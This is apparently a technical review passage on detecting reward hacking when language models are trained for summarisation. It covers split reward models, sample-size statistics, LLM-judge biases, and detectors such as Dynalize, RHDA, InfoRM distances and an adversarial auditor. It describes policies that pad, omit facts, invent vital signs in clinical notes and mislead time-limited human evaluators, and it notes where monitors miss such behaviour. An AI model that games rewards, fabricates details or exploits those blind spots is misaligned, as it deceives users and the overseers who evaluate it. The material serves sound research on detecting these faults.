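| Up | Up | Down | Longer | The reward and the judge both favour padding | These readers want shorter summaries than the users do |
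| Up | Up | Down | Shorter | The reward and the judge both ignore omissions | These readers want more detail than the product allows |
| Up | Down | Up | Longer | Readers like the length, or miss errors that the judge finds | The judge marks down useful detail |
| Up | Down | Up | Shorter | Readers miss omissions that the judge finds | The judge favours length |
| Up | Down | Down | Longer | Reward hacking by padding | The later checkpoint had harder posts |
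| Up | Down | Down | Shorter | Reward hacking by omission | The later checkpoint had posts with more to cover |
| Up | Flat | Flat | Either | The policy learned mannerisms that only the reward model scores highly | The sample is too small to show a real gain |
| Flat or down | Down | Down | Either | Training failed in some other way, for example by becoming unstable | A bug cut the summaries off |

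If every checkpoint summarises the same posts, harder posts can't explain a difference between checkpoints. Counting the key facts in each summary helps test most of the other explanations, because it separates useful length from padding. If length hasn't changed, the developer should check accuracy and copying instead.

### Two reward models from one set of labels

A team that has human labels but no suitable outside judge can make one by dividing the labels. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) did this for a chat assistant at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. One model supplied the reward in training, and the other only scored the policy's answers.

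The experiments used models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. At every size, the scores from the training reward model and the test model agreed closely at first and then diverged, with the test model's score lower. With the largest reward models, the divergence began after about 150,000 training samples. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones. Policies trained against small reward models eventually received low scores from the 52-billion-parameter test model.

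Only a test score that falls from one checkpoint to the next suggests reward hacking. A gap between the two scores, like the gap between predicted and actual preference in the OpenAI project, does not by itself mean that the answers are getting worse.

Splitting the preference labels between two reward models leaves each with only half to learn from. A developer could use the split in a trial run and then train the final reward model on all the labels, but the stopping point would come from a different reward model. The stopping point also depends on the data. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) compared two reward models trained this way under best-of-n. On one set of chat preferences they diverged only at high n, while on another they diverged from about four responses.

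Bai and colleagues warn that the two models may fail in the same way, and their data contain a likely example. Their labellers often preferred answers with web addresses that did not work. Both halves of the labels would include this preference, so the test model's scores could not reveal that a policy had learned to invent addresses. Similarly, splitting the 2019 summarisation labels would have produced two reward models that both gave higher scores to copied sentences. Starting the test model from a different pretrained model would remove some shared errors, but not those in the labels. Bai and colleagues regard human comparisons of checkpoints as the rigorous test, and used the split because human labels are slow and expensive to collect.

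### How many summaries to compare

Suppose a judge prefers one checkpoint's summaries to the human-written references on 58% of 300 posts, and a later checkpoint's on 50% of another 300. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.58 × 0.42 / 300 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 300) = 0.041

The 8-point fall is about two standard errors, which is borderline at the usual 5% significance level. A test this noisy would also miss a true 8-point fall about half the time.

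Giving both checkpoints the same 300 posts usually makes their win rates easier to compare. Some posts are easy to summarise and some have weak references, so the two checkpoints tend to win and lose on the same posts. The table shows two invented sets of results with the same win rates.

| Result on a post | Outcomes unrelated | Outcomes related |
|---|---|---|
| Both checkpoints win | 87 | 120 |
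| Only the earlier one wins | 87 | 54 |
| Only the later one wins | 63 | 30 |
| Both lose | 63 | 96 |

Posts on which both win or both lose contribute nothing to the difference. If b is the number that only the earlier checkpoint wins, c the number that only the later one wins, and n the number of posts, the standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

This gives a standard error of 4.1 points for the unrelated outcomes and 3.0 points for the related ones. With related outcomes, the fall is 2.6 standard errors, and the chance of detecting a true fall of this size rises from about 50% to 75% without any extra summaries. Showing each pair in both orders does not have the same effect, because the 600 verdicts still cover only 300 posts.

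Looking for a peak among many checkpoints can also make win rates appear to fall when they haven't. Suppose eight checkpoints all have a true win rate of 55%, and a judge measures each on a separate set of 300 posts. The highest of the eight measurements will on average be about 4 points above the last one by chance. Developers can avoid this by finding the peak on half of the posts and measuring the fall from it on the other half.

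Detecting rare faults takes much larger samples. The multi-document study found no overused topic words in 200 randomly chosen summaries. If a share p of all summaries had the fault, the chance of seeing none in 200 would be (1 − p)²⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is 1.5%. The result is therefore compatible with a rate of up to about 1.5%. At that rate, a service that writes 10,000 summaries a day could produce 150 faulty ones a day. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 summaries without the fault.

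The limit also assumes that readers notice every case. If they notice only half, it doubles to 3%. The limit applies only to the fault they were looking for, so 200 summaries without repeated topic words could still contain plenty of padding or invented detail.

### Which outputs experts should label

Reading 3,000 summaries is expensive, especially if the readers have to be doctors or lawyers. Dandapanthula and colleagues looked for a better way to choose a few outputs for experts to label. Their procedure uses these labels to correct the judge before the main training run starts.

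They prove an upper limit on how much is lost by training on the corrected judge r instead of the true reward h:

loss ≤ (β / 2) × C × Var(h − r)

Here β is the optimisation pressure, and the variance measures how much the corrected judge's errors vary across the kind of outputs experts label. The coverage factor C is large when training could make common an output that the experts would hardly ever see. If an output has a probability of 20% after training and 0.1% in the sample for labelling, C is at least 200.

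The true reward is unknown, so the team considers every reward within a set distance of the judge's. For each output, the team finds the highest probability that training on any of those rewards could give it. Rescaling these probabilities to sum to 1 gives the envelope distribution, which has the lowest worst-case C of any way of choosing outputs.

To sample from the envelope, a developer first trains a trial policy against the uncorrected judge. The developer then draws outputs from this policy and keeps the ones it rarely writes more often than the ones it favours. In the simplest case, an output that the trial policy writes with probability s has this chance of being kept:

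1 / (1 + (c − 1)s)

The constant c sets how strongly the procedure favours rare outputs. With c = 10 and only three possible summaries, the sample would look like this:

| Summary | Share of the trial policy's output | Chance of keeping it | Share of the labelled sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 11% | 62.7% |
| B | 9% | 55% | 31.5% |
| C | 1% | 92% | 5.8% |

Twenty labels on the trial policy's ordinary output would miss summary C 82% of the time, compared with 30% for twenty labels on envelope samples.

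The main experiment is close to summarisation. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, wrote clinical notes from transcripts of conversations between doctors and patients. Qwen3-8B judged the notes using a rubric for completeness, giving up to 2 points for each of nine elements, such as symptoms, vital signs and treatment plan. The reward was the total divided by 18. The rubric gave points for documented vital signs without requiring that they appear in the conversation.

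The team used GPT-5.6 Terra in place of the physicians. It rated each note's quality from 0 to 1 and counted unsupported claims and invented numerical vital signs. The team classed a note with three or more invented values as a severe fabrication.

In one conversation, the doctor says only that the patient's vital signs look "completely normal". The resulting note gives a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and three other readings. The judge gave the note 18 out of 18 points. GPT-5.6 Terra rated its quality at 0.5 and counted 12 unsupported claims and six invented values (blood pressure counts as two).

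For each correction, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the judge's rubric using eight labelled notes, taken either from the untrained model's ordinary output or from the envelope. The team then trained the note writer with DPO against each corrected judge and repeated everything with three random seeds. The table gives averages over 192 notes for each trained policy and 64 for the untrained model. The completeness scores come from the original judge.

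| Training updates | Notes labelled | Quality | Severe fabrication | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.651 | 1.6% | 0.830 |
| 32 | Ordinary | 0.663 | 0.5% | 0.839 |
| 32 | Envelope | 0.659 | 0.5% | 0.831 |
| 64 | Ordinary | 0.589 | 15.1% | 0.860 |
| 64 | Envelope | 0.666 | 2.1% | 0.846 |
| 128 | Ordinary | 0.563 | 19.8% | 0.875 |
| 128 | Envelope | 0.658 | 1.0% | 0.852 |

With labels on ordinary notes, completeness rose while quality fell below that of the untrained model, and a fifth of the notes contained severe fabrications. With labels on envelope notes, completeness rose less, quality stayed about level and fabrication remained rare. The difference in quality after 128 updates was 0.095 (95% interval 0.049 to 0.150). After 32 updates, the two versions were nearly identical, so a developer who checked only then would have seen no problem.

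Ordinary labels helped only slightly. In one seed, the team also trained against the uncorrected judge for 64 updates, and 15 of 64 notes had severe fabrications. Correcting the judge with ordinary notes reduced this to 13, and correcting it with envelope notes reduced it to zero.

One reason is that severe fabrications are rare in ordinary notes. At a rate of 1.6%, there is an 88% chance that a set of eight contains none. The rewritten rubrics suggest a second reason. In that same seed, the rubric from ordinary notes warned against inventing vital signs, but a false claim normally only capped the element at 1 point out of 2, while omitting the element scored 0. Inventing numbers could therefore still score higher than leaving them out. The rubric from envelope notes gave any invented set of numbers 0.

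Labelling notes straight from the trial policy, without the envelope's step of favouring rare ones, worked about as well. After 64 updates, this gave a quality of 0.680 and one severe fabrication in 192 notes, compared with 0.666 and four for the envelope. The experiment is good evidence for labelling the output of a policy that has already trained against the judge, but it gives little support for the envelope's extra step. That step mattered in a simulation where the judge overrated four kinds of bad output by different amounts. The trial policy concentrated on the most overrated kind, so labels on its output corrected only that one.

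An earlier version of the experiment had different models in every role and 1,600 notes per condition, but only one seed. Severe fabrications rose from 0.8% before training to 22.1% with the uncorrected judge and 17.4% after correction with ordinary notes, but fell to 0.2% after correction with envelope notes.

No physician rated any notes, and in the main experiment GPT-5.6 Terra both supplied the labels and scored the results. If Terra consistently missed a type of error, the correction would not remove that error and the evaluation would not show it. Invented numbers are easy to check against a transcript, so the fabrication counts are probably more reliable than the quality ratings. The size of the effect is uncertain, with an interval of 5 to 41 percentage points for the reduction in severe fabrication after 128 updates.

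### Errors that LLM judges share

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested whether LLM judges favour their own summaries in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised 1,000 articles from each of XSum and CNN/DM, and each model then compared its own summaries with those written by the other models and by people.

Their test for bias needs no human ratings. Suppose GPT-4 chose its own summaries over GPT-3.5's 70% of the time. An unbiased GPT-3.5 with the same standards would then choose its own 30% of the time. If GPT-3.5 instead chose its own 55% of the time, the two figures would add up to 125%, and at least one of the models must be favouring itself. For every pair of models, the measured figures added up to more than 100%. All three models preferred their own summaries most strongly when the alternative was human-written.

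After fine-tuning on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 could identify their own summaries more than 90% of the time, and models that were better at this also favoured their own summaries more. When XSum summaries carried false source labels, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to choose the one labelled as their own, which is a good reason to hide the source of every summary. Swapping the order of the summaries reversed GPT-4's choice in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5's in 58% and Llama 2's in 89%.

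These models are old, and without human ratings the study can't show how far the judges' choices differed from readers'. A constant bias would do little harm, because it would raise or lower every checkpoint's win rate by a similar amount. A bias towards something that training changes is more dangerous, because the win rate can then rise without any gain in quality. This can happen if a policy's style moves closer to the judge's own during training, or if the summaries get longer and the judge favours length, as the one behind AlpacaEval did.

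A different model from the same company may not be independent enough to serve as the judge. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured how much judges favoured models trained on text written by the judge or a related model. The average bias score was 23.6% when the judge itself had written the text, 8.9% when a model from the same series had, and 2.8% when a model from a different series in the same family had. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same provider, because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given.

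A panel from several companies helps less than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. This resembles checking a summary against its source. For each of the 1,000 items in the main test, 100 people had already given their answers, and the majority counted as correct. The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth is

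n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.2 votes, and no number of judges with that correlation could be worth more than 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

A third of the items were ones on which people disagreed most, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable minority views. But Kohli attributes only 7% of the panel's shortfall to item difficulty, and found a similar number of effective votes when the task was to choose the better of two answers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested two commercial decision models alongside LLM judges and found that both kinds tended to make the same errors, so decision models may not help either.

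Two or three judges from different families are therefore nearly as informative as nine, and the money for the rest is better spent on human readers. Before training starts, a developer can also test each judge on pairs of summaries where one has a known fault, such as a sound summary and a padded copy. A judge that prefers the padded copy can't be used to check for length, even if many other judges agree with it.

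### When people miss the errors

Reward training can make human readers more likely to misjudge a model's output. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared language models before and after reward training on two tasks with known answers. The models answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens and argued for their choices, or wrote short programs. Evaluators had three minutes to check an answer and ten to check a program, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

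The question-answering policies were trained against a reward model. One version of the reward model learned from general chat preferences, and another from people's verdicts on similar arguments. For programs, the reward was for passing the two easiest tests. The last column of the table covers only cases the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
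|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more of the models' outputs after training, although the models hardly became more accurate. The evaluators had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes for answers both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained models made up more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. Wen and colleagues argue that a developer who spot-checks a few outputs could be fooled in the same way.

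They present this as the result of ordinary training, but other researchers dispute that. These researchers found that the code cut each passage to 482 tokens before the policy saw it, which made most questions impossible to answer. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could judge an argument only by how convincing it sounded. The researchers reran the experiment with the general reward model, gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer policy model and had it reason before answering. In this rerun, reward and accuracy rose together.

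The original team replied that cutting long inputs is common in practice, and that withholding the passage imitates evaluators who have no time to read it. The critics did not repeat the human study, and they reran only one of the three settings. When they reintroduced the missing text problem in their new setup, accuracy was much lower but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the choice of model or prompt must also have contributed to the original result. Similar cuts affected about 30% of the programming problems, but the critics doubted that these explained most of the effect there.

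The criticism weakens the claim that standard reward training makes models misleading, but people who read the outputs still approved far more wrong answers from the trained models than from the untrained ones. Training would similarly favour summaries that sound right if the reward model never saw the source, or saw only its beginning.

When the source is long and time is short, readers of summaries, like the evaluators, can easily see that a summary is clumsy, but they have to read the source to find an omission or a false detail. A developer can measure the problem by giving a few readers unlimited time to check every statement in a subset of summaries from each checkpoint and list the missing key facts. If the time-limited readers approved 20% of the faulty summaries from the SFT model and 40% of those from the last checkpoint, their approval rate has become a worse guide to accuracy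 during training. Planting known errors in summaries takes less work, but it may underestimate the problem because the planted errors have not gone through training that favours convincing ones.

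## Detection from training samples and model internals

Outside judges score a policy only at checkpoints. Between checkpoints, a developer still has every summary the policy writes, its reward, and often the reward model's activations (the numbers its layers compute when processing the summary). Several methods check this data for signs of reward hacking and can run at nearly every training step. Their warnings are useful only if they coincide with worse summaries, and researchers have tested this almost entirely on tasks other than summarisation.

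### Counting features in every batch

The easiest signals to compute are average length, the share of text copied from the source, KL divergence, and how many outputs start with the same words.

Counting repeated words in a model's outputs during training can help reveal reward hacking. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained an open 35-billion-parameter model to write a counsellor's next reply to a patient, using a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. When they trained on this reward alone, it rose throughout the 200 steps. The model's score on MindEval, a benchmark in which an LLM judge rates simulated conversations from 1 to 6, peaked at 3.69 but averaged 3.39 near the end. The share of replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. In their creative-writing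 task, almost every story contained the word "galactic" by the end, whatever the prompt, and the score on a writing benchmark fell from 58.9 to 56.0 out of 100.

A program can find such habits without knowing them in advance by comparing how often each opening or short phrase occurs in the current batch and in the SFT model's outputs. Suppose a phrase opens 1% of the SFT model's summaries and 5% of a batch of 512. The phrase then opens about 26 summaries in the batch, when about 5 would be expected. If the summaries are independent, that difference is nine standard deviations, which would stand out even if the program checked 10,000 phrases.

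A change in one of these counts does not show that quality has fallen:

| Signal | Possible fault | Harmless explanation | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher KL divergence | The policy has moved towards overrated text | It has learned to write better summaries | Exploits close to the SFT model |
| Longer summaries | Padding | More key facts | Invented details that replace true ones |
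| Shorter summaries | Omission | Less padding | Errors in what remains |
| More copying | Extracts instead of summaries | Exact names and figures | Padding in the policy's own words |
| Repeated openings | A template that the reward model overrates | A format that suits the task | Faults with varied wording |

The faults found in one training run are also a poor guide to those in the next. Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model with about 15,000 extra pairs that taught it to reject the faults they had found. Its accuracy barely changed (78.6%, compared with 78.5%), and a new policy still learned to exploit it, mostly through different faults.

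### A language model that reads the samples

Baldo and colleagues designed a method called Dynalize to find new habits during training and penalise them. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 outputs from the latest batch, two for each of 16 prompts, along with their rewards and whether each output scored above or below the average for its prompt. It looks for flaws in the higher-scoring outputs, because training makes those outputs more common. If it finds the same flaw under at least two prompts, it writes a criterion describing it. A smaller model then checks every new output against the current criteria, and each match lowers the output's reward by 0.5.

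In counselling, the method found 20 flaws. The first, found at step 5, was crediting patients with insights they had not expressed. Another was asking several questions at once. The criterion covering "Okay" openings was not added until step 47, and before then these openings spread just as they did without penalties. Counting first words could therefore have caught them sooner.

With Dynalize, the MindEval score averaged 3.84 near the end of training, 0.45 points higher than with the reward model alone. Because the language model that judged the benchmark had also proposed the penalties, two other models rated the same conversations. Dynalize's advantage was 0.46 points in one model's ratings and 0.64 in the other's. All three judges were language models, and the patients were simulated.

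These results show that the whole procedure helped, but not how accurate its warnings were. The team didn't measure how many of the 20 criteria described harmless habits. During training on the reward model alone, the average number of criteria matched per reply almost tripled, to more than four. Replies must therefore have matched more than one on average before any reward hacking began, so a rise in matches is better evidence of reward hacking than any single match.

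The method can also miss rare flaws because its samples are small. If outputs are independent, a flaw in 10% of them will appear under at least two of the 16 prompts in 84% of samples, compared with only 4% of samples for a flaw in 1% of outputs. Over the 40 samples in a 200-step run, the rarer flaw has about an 80% chance of appearing under at least two prompts in the same sample at least once, but the language model must still detect it.

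Baldo and colleagues did not try Dynalize on summaries. It would probably detect padding and stock phrases easily, since they are visible in the text. To detect omissions, the language model would have to compare each summary with its source, because an omission leaves no trace in the summary. The method also can't detect a flaw before the policy starts to produce it.

### Testing detectors on planted biases

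In an ordinary training run, nobody knows exactly when reward hacking began, so nobody can say whether an alarm was early, late or false. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* solves this with CHERRL, a test bed in which the researchers plant the bias themselves. One LLM judge scores each output against the task's rubric. A second judge checks for a chosen feature, such as a sentence in which the output praises itself. The training reward is

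R = rubric score + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. The researchers can see both parts of the reward, but a detector sees only the total.

The paper dates the onset of hacking to the first step at which the planted bias adds at least 0.08 to 0.12 points to the average reward and the feature appears in at least 15% to 30% of the highest-scoring outputs. It uses the most common date across 12 combinations of these thresholds. Each output with the feature gains 0.5 points, so the first condition is met only when at least 16% to 24% of all outputs have the feature. Even a detector that identifies the onset exactly therefore finds the hacking only after it is well established.

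The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each of four planted biases on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. Six of the eight runs led to hacking. Hacking started sooner when the feature that the bias favoured had tended to appear in good answers early in training. Polite closing phrases in health answers took hold by step 68, but self-praise, which was more common in poor answers, didn't do so until step 460 or later. Six runs are too few to establish a rule. If the pattern holds for summaries, a policy will exploit a bias towards length early, because longer summaries usually cover more.

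The paper's own detector, RHDA, is a language-model agent that can read outputs from any training step and run calculations on them. It compares early and late outputs, guesses what the policy is exploiting, and searches for the step where that exploit became common. The table compares RHDA with a general coding agent and a fixed monitor. All three use the same language model. The fixed monitor reads three outputs, including the policy's reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judges each step separately.

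| Planted bias and task | Onset (range over thresholds) | RHDA | Coding agent | Fixed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise, instructions | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 490 | 332 |
| Certain words, instructions | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 220 | 169 |
| Format, instructions | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 341 | 283 |
| Certain words, health | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 96 | Missed |
| Polite phrases, health | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 91 | Missed |
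| Self-praise, health | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 474 | Missed |

RHDA found all six cases and was 20 steps off on average, compared with 33 for the coding agent. The fixed monitor missed three, and showing it the rewards did not help. A polite ending looks normal in a single answer and suspicious only in comparison with earlier answers, and the fixed monitor could not make that comparison.

RHDA was better at identifying when the hacking happened than what caused it. In the run with polite phrases, it attributed the hacking to padding with comments about the answer itself. In the health run with certain words, it attributed the hacking to longer answers, although it cited the right phrase as evidence.

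RHDA worked from complete logs, including late outputs in which the habit was obvious. The test therefore shows that RHDA can identify when reward hacking began after a run has finished, but not that it would have detected the hacking at step 75 of a live run. When the team limited RHDA's tool calls, it often placed the start of hacking near the end of training. The test also gives no false-alarm rate, because all six logs contained hacking and the team left out the two runs that did not. The planted features were all visible habits of wording or format, and neither task was summarisation.

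### Distance inside a compressed reward model

A detector can also look at how the reward model represents an output. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, built a reward model for this purpose, called InfoRM. It first condenses each output into a short list of numbers, 128 or 256 of them, and then computes the reward from that list alone. Training minimises

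loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) + β [KL(q⁺ ‖ N) + KL(q⁻ ‖ N)]

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. In the second, q⁺ and q⁻ are the distributions from which the model draws the lists for the preferred and rejected outputs, and N is a standard normal distribution. This term pulls the distribution for every output towards N, which encourages the model to keep only differences that help predict labellers' choices. The weight β sets how strongly the model compresses the text.

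To monitor a policy, the developer computes these lists for a large set of SFT outputs and finds their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. For a new output with the list s, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

d² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

This measures distance relative to how much SFT outputs vary in each direction. Suppose the list has only two numbers, which vary independently among SFT outputs with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A summary that differs from the mean only in the first number, by 4, has a d² of (4/2)² = 4. One that differs only in the second, by 2, has a d² of (2/0.5)² = 16, so it is more unusual even though it is closer to the mean in ordinary distance.

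If the lists for SFT outputs follow a normal distribution, their d² follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per number in the list. This distribution gives each output a p-value, the chance that an SFT output would lie at least as far out. For a list of two numbers, the p-value is e^(−d²/2), which is 14% for the first summary and 0.03% for the second. The test flags outputs with a p-value below 0.01. Miao and colleagues call the flagged share of the policy's outputs the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP).

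The threshold is the distance that 1% of SFT outputs exceed, so the test flags about 1% of normal outputs. Among 1,000 summaries from an unchanged SFT model, it would flag about 10, and any count from 4 to 16 would be unremarkable. A single flag is therefore weak evidence. If 1% of a policy's summaries were hacked and the test caught all of them, about half of the flags would still be false alarms. A flagged share well above 1% suggests a problem with the policy.

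The test may also flag more than 1% of normal outputs, because Miao and colleagues discard the SFT outputs furthest from the mean to make the rest look more like a normal distribution. Similar outputs from the policy would probably be flagged. A developer can check this by running the test on fresh SFT summaries.

To validate the distance, the team had GPT-4 label outputs as hacked or normal. Across four language models and 15 datasets, hacked outputs lay much further from the SFT outputs than normal ones. When the policy trained on an ordinary reward model, the MOP stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. The team shows the separation in plots but does not report rates of missed cases or false alarms.

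The validation's weak point is its reliance on an LLM judge to decide which outputs were hacked. The judge's prompt listed severe repetition, refusing harmless requests and straying from the question as faults. These faults make an output unusual, so measuring its distance from normal outputs is a good way to find them. A fluent summary that omitted the main fact or invented a date would not clearly match any of these faults, so the study can't show whether the distance would detect it.

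The team trained the SFT model, the reward model and the policy on TL;DR. GPT-4 preferred summaries from the InfoRM policy to those from the comparison methods. This is evidence that InfoRM is a good source of reward, but it does not test the detector. TL;DR was not among the 15 datasets used for validation, and the team reports no MOP for summaries.

The method also depends on the special reward model. Outputs that were unusual in an ordinary reward model's activations were not reliably hacked ones. Because the method tests each output separately, it could also miss a habit like the "Okay" openings, which are normal in any one reply.

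Miao and colleagues also subtract the distance from the reward as a penalty, which improved GPT-4's ratings of the outputs in most comparisons. But once a policy is trained with this penalty, a low MOP is no longer independent evidence that its outputs are good.

### A detector trained against a deliberate hacker

Another way to use activations is to train a classifier on examples of exploitation. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) generates these examples with a policy trained to exploit a frozen reward model. A second network, the auditor, reads the reward model's activations just before the final score and estimates the probability that an output is genuine. The policy receives less reward when the auditor detects an exploit, so each has to adapt to the other.

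Some of the hacker's high-scoring outputs may be good, so the team chooses the auditor's examples of exploitation by a suspicion score:

S = (1 − C) × G

G measures excess reward. If the labellers' preferred answer has a reward of 2, the rejected answer 1 and the hacker's answer 3.5, then G is (3.5 − 2) / (2 − 1) = 1.5. C measures whether the hacker's answer differs from the rejected one in the same way as the preferred answer does, using the cosine of the angle between those two differences in the activations. If C is 0.9, the suspicion score is only 0.15. If C is 0.1, the score is 1.35, because the answer has gained a lot of reward in a way that labellers' choices don't explain.

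The team tested the auditor on three kinds of exploitation: agreeing with users' mistakes, writing needlessly long answers, and cheating on programming tests. The length task is the closest to summarisation because it uses ROUGE-L to compare outputs with reference summaries.

| Task | Genuine outputs flagged | Exploits missed |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with mistakes | 6.8% | 8.6% |
| Length | 4.4% | 6.8% |
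| Programming tests | 5.6% | 5.2% |

The auditor's average AUC, the chance that it scores a random genuine output higher than a random exploit, was 0.82, which is less favourable than the error rates in the table. A detector with those error rates would have an AUC of at least 0.85 on every task, so the two results can't come from the same test. The AUC is the safer guide to how the auditor would perform on new outputs.

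The auditor's scores averaged 0.89 for 500 genuine outputs and 0.21 for 500 exploits with similarly high rewards. GPT-4, which judged only the text, averaged 0.78 and 0.34. The activations may therefore contain information that is hard to get from the text, but the auditor, unlike GPT-4, had also trained on thousands of relevant examples.

Testing a detector on equal numbers of genuine and exploitative outputs makes it look more useful than it would be early in training, when exploits are rare. If 2% of a summariser's outputs exploited a bias towards length, then at the error rates in the table, only about 30% of the summaries the auditor flagged would be exploits.

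An auditor trained on one kind of exploitation recognises only some other kinds. When it was trained on agreeing with mistakes and tested on length, or the reverse, the AUC was 0.75 to 0.77. Between either of these and programming, the AUC fell to between 0.55 and 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. An auditor trained to recognise padding might therefore miss invented facts. Beigi and colleagues add that the method may not catch failures caused by bad preference labels. With the summarisation labels of 2019, for example, the examples given to the auditor as genuine would have included many copied summaries.

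A classifier could read the policy's activations in the same way. Baldo and colleagues suggest checking them for signs of hacking before any appear in the outputs, but leave this to future work. Because training keeps changing the policy but not the reward model, a classifier fitted to the policy's early activations may stop working.

The policy's written reasoning is easier to monitor. In the creative-writing run, the share of reasoning passages that named the Reddit forum from which the prompts came rose from 1% to 59%, although the reward model never scored the reasoning. Monitoring only the stories would have missed this.

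### Which warnings came in time

The MOP has the best direct evidence of giving an early warning, meaning one that comes before quality has fallen much. Miao and colleagues used it to decide when to stop training a policy on an ordinary reward model, and GPT-4 rated the resulting policy above both the fully trained one and one trained with a KL penalty. They tested this on two sets of chat prompts with one language model.

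Dynalize and the auditor also acted early enough to help, but the evidence is less direct because both methods changed the reward as well as monitoring for hacking. On the length task with one model, the auditor kept outputs to 157 tokens, against 341 under ordinary training, and raised the win rate over the SFT model from 56% to 67%. RHDA only confirmed and dated hacking that was already in the logs.

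Simple counts can change early, as the number of "Okay" openings did, but they need a second check to show whether the change is harmful. In summarisation training on TL;DR, length and copying both rose, as did disagreement between reward models. The self-internalisation gap peaked close to the best checkpoint in rubric training, but researchers tested it on medical and science questions rather than summaries.

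None of the detectors described here has a measured false-alarm rate on live summarisation runs. A developer could test a detector on several runs with a planted bias and several short runs without one. The bias could be a bonus of 0.5 added to the reward of every TL;DR summary that ends with "What should I do?". The runs with the bonus would show how soon the detector responds. The runs without it would show how often the detector raises a false alarm, provided outside judges find no fall in quality in those runs. A second set of runs should reward the omission of a key fact, because a detector that notices a repeated question may still miss an omitted fact.
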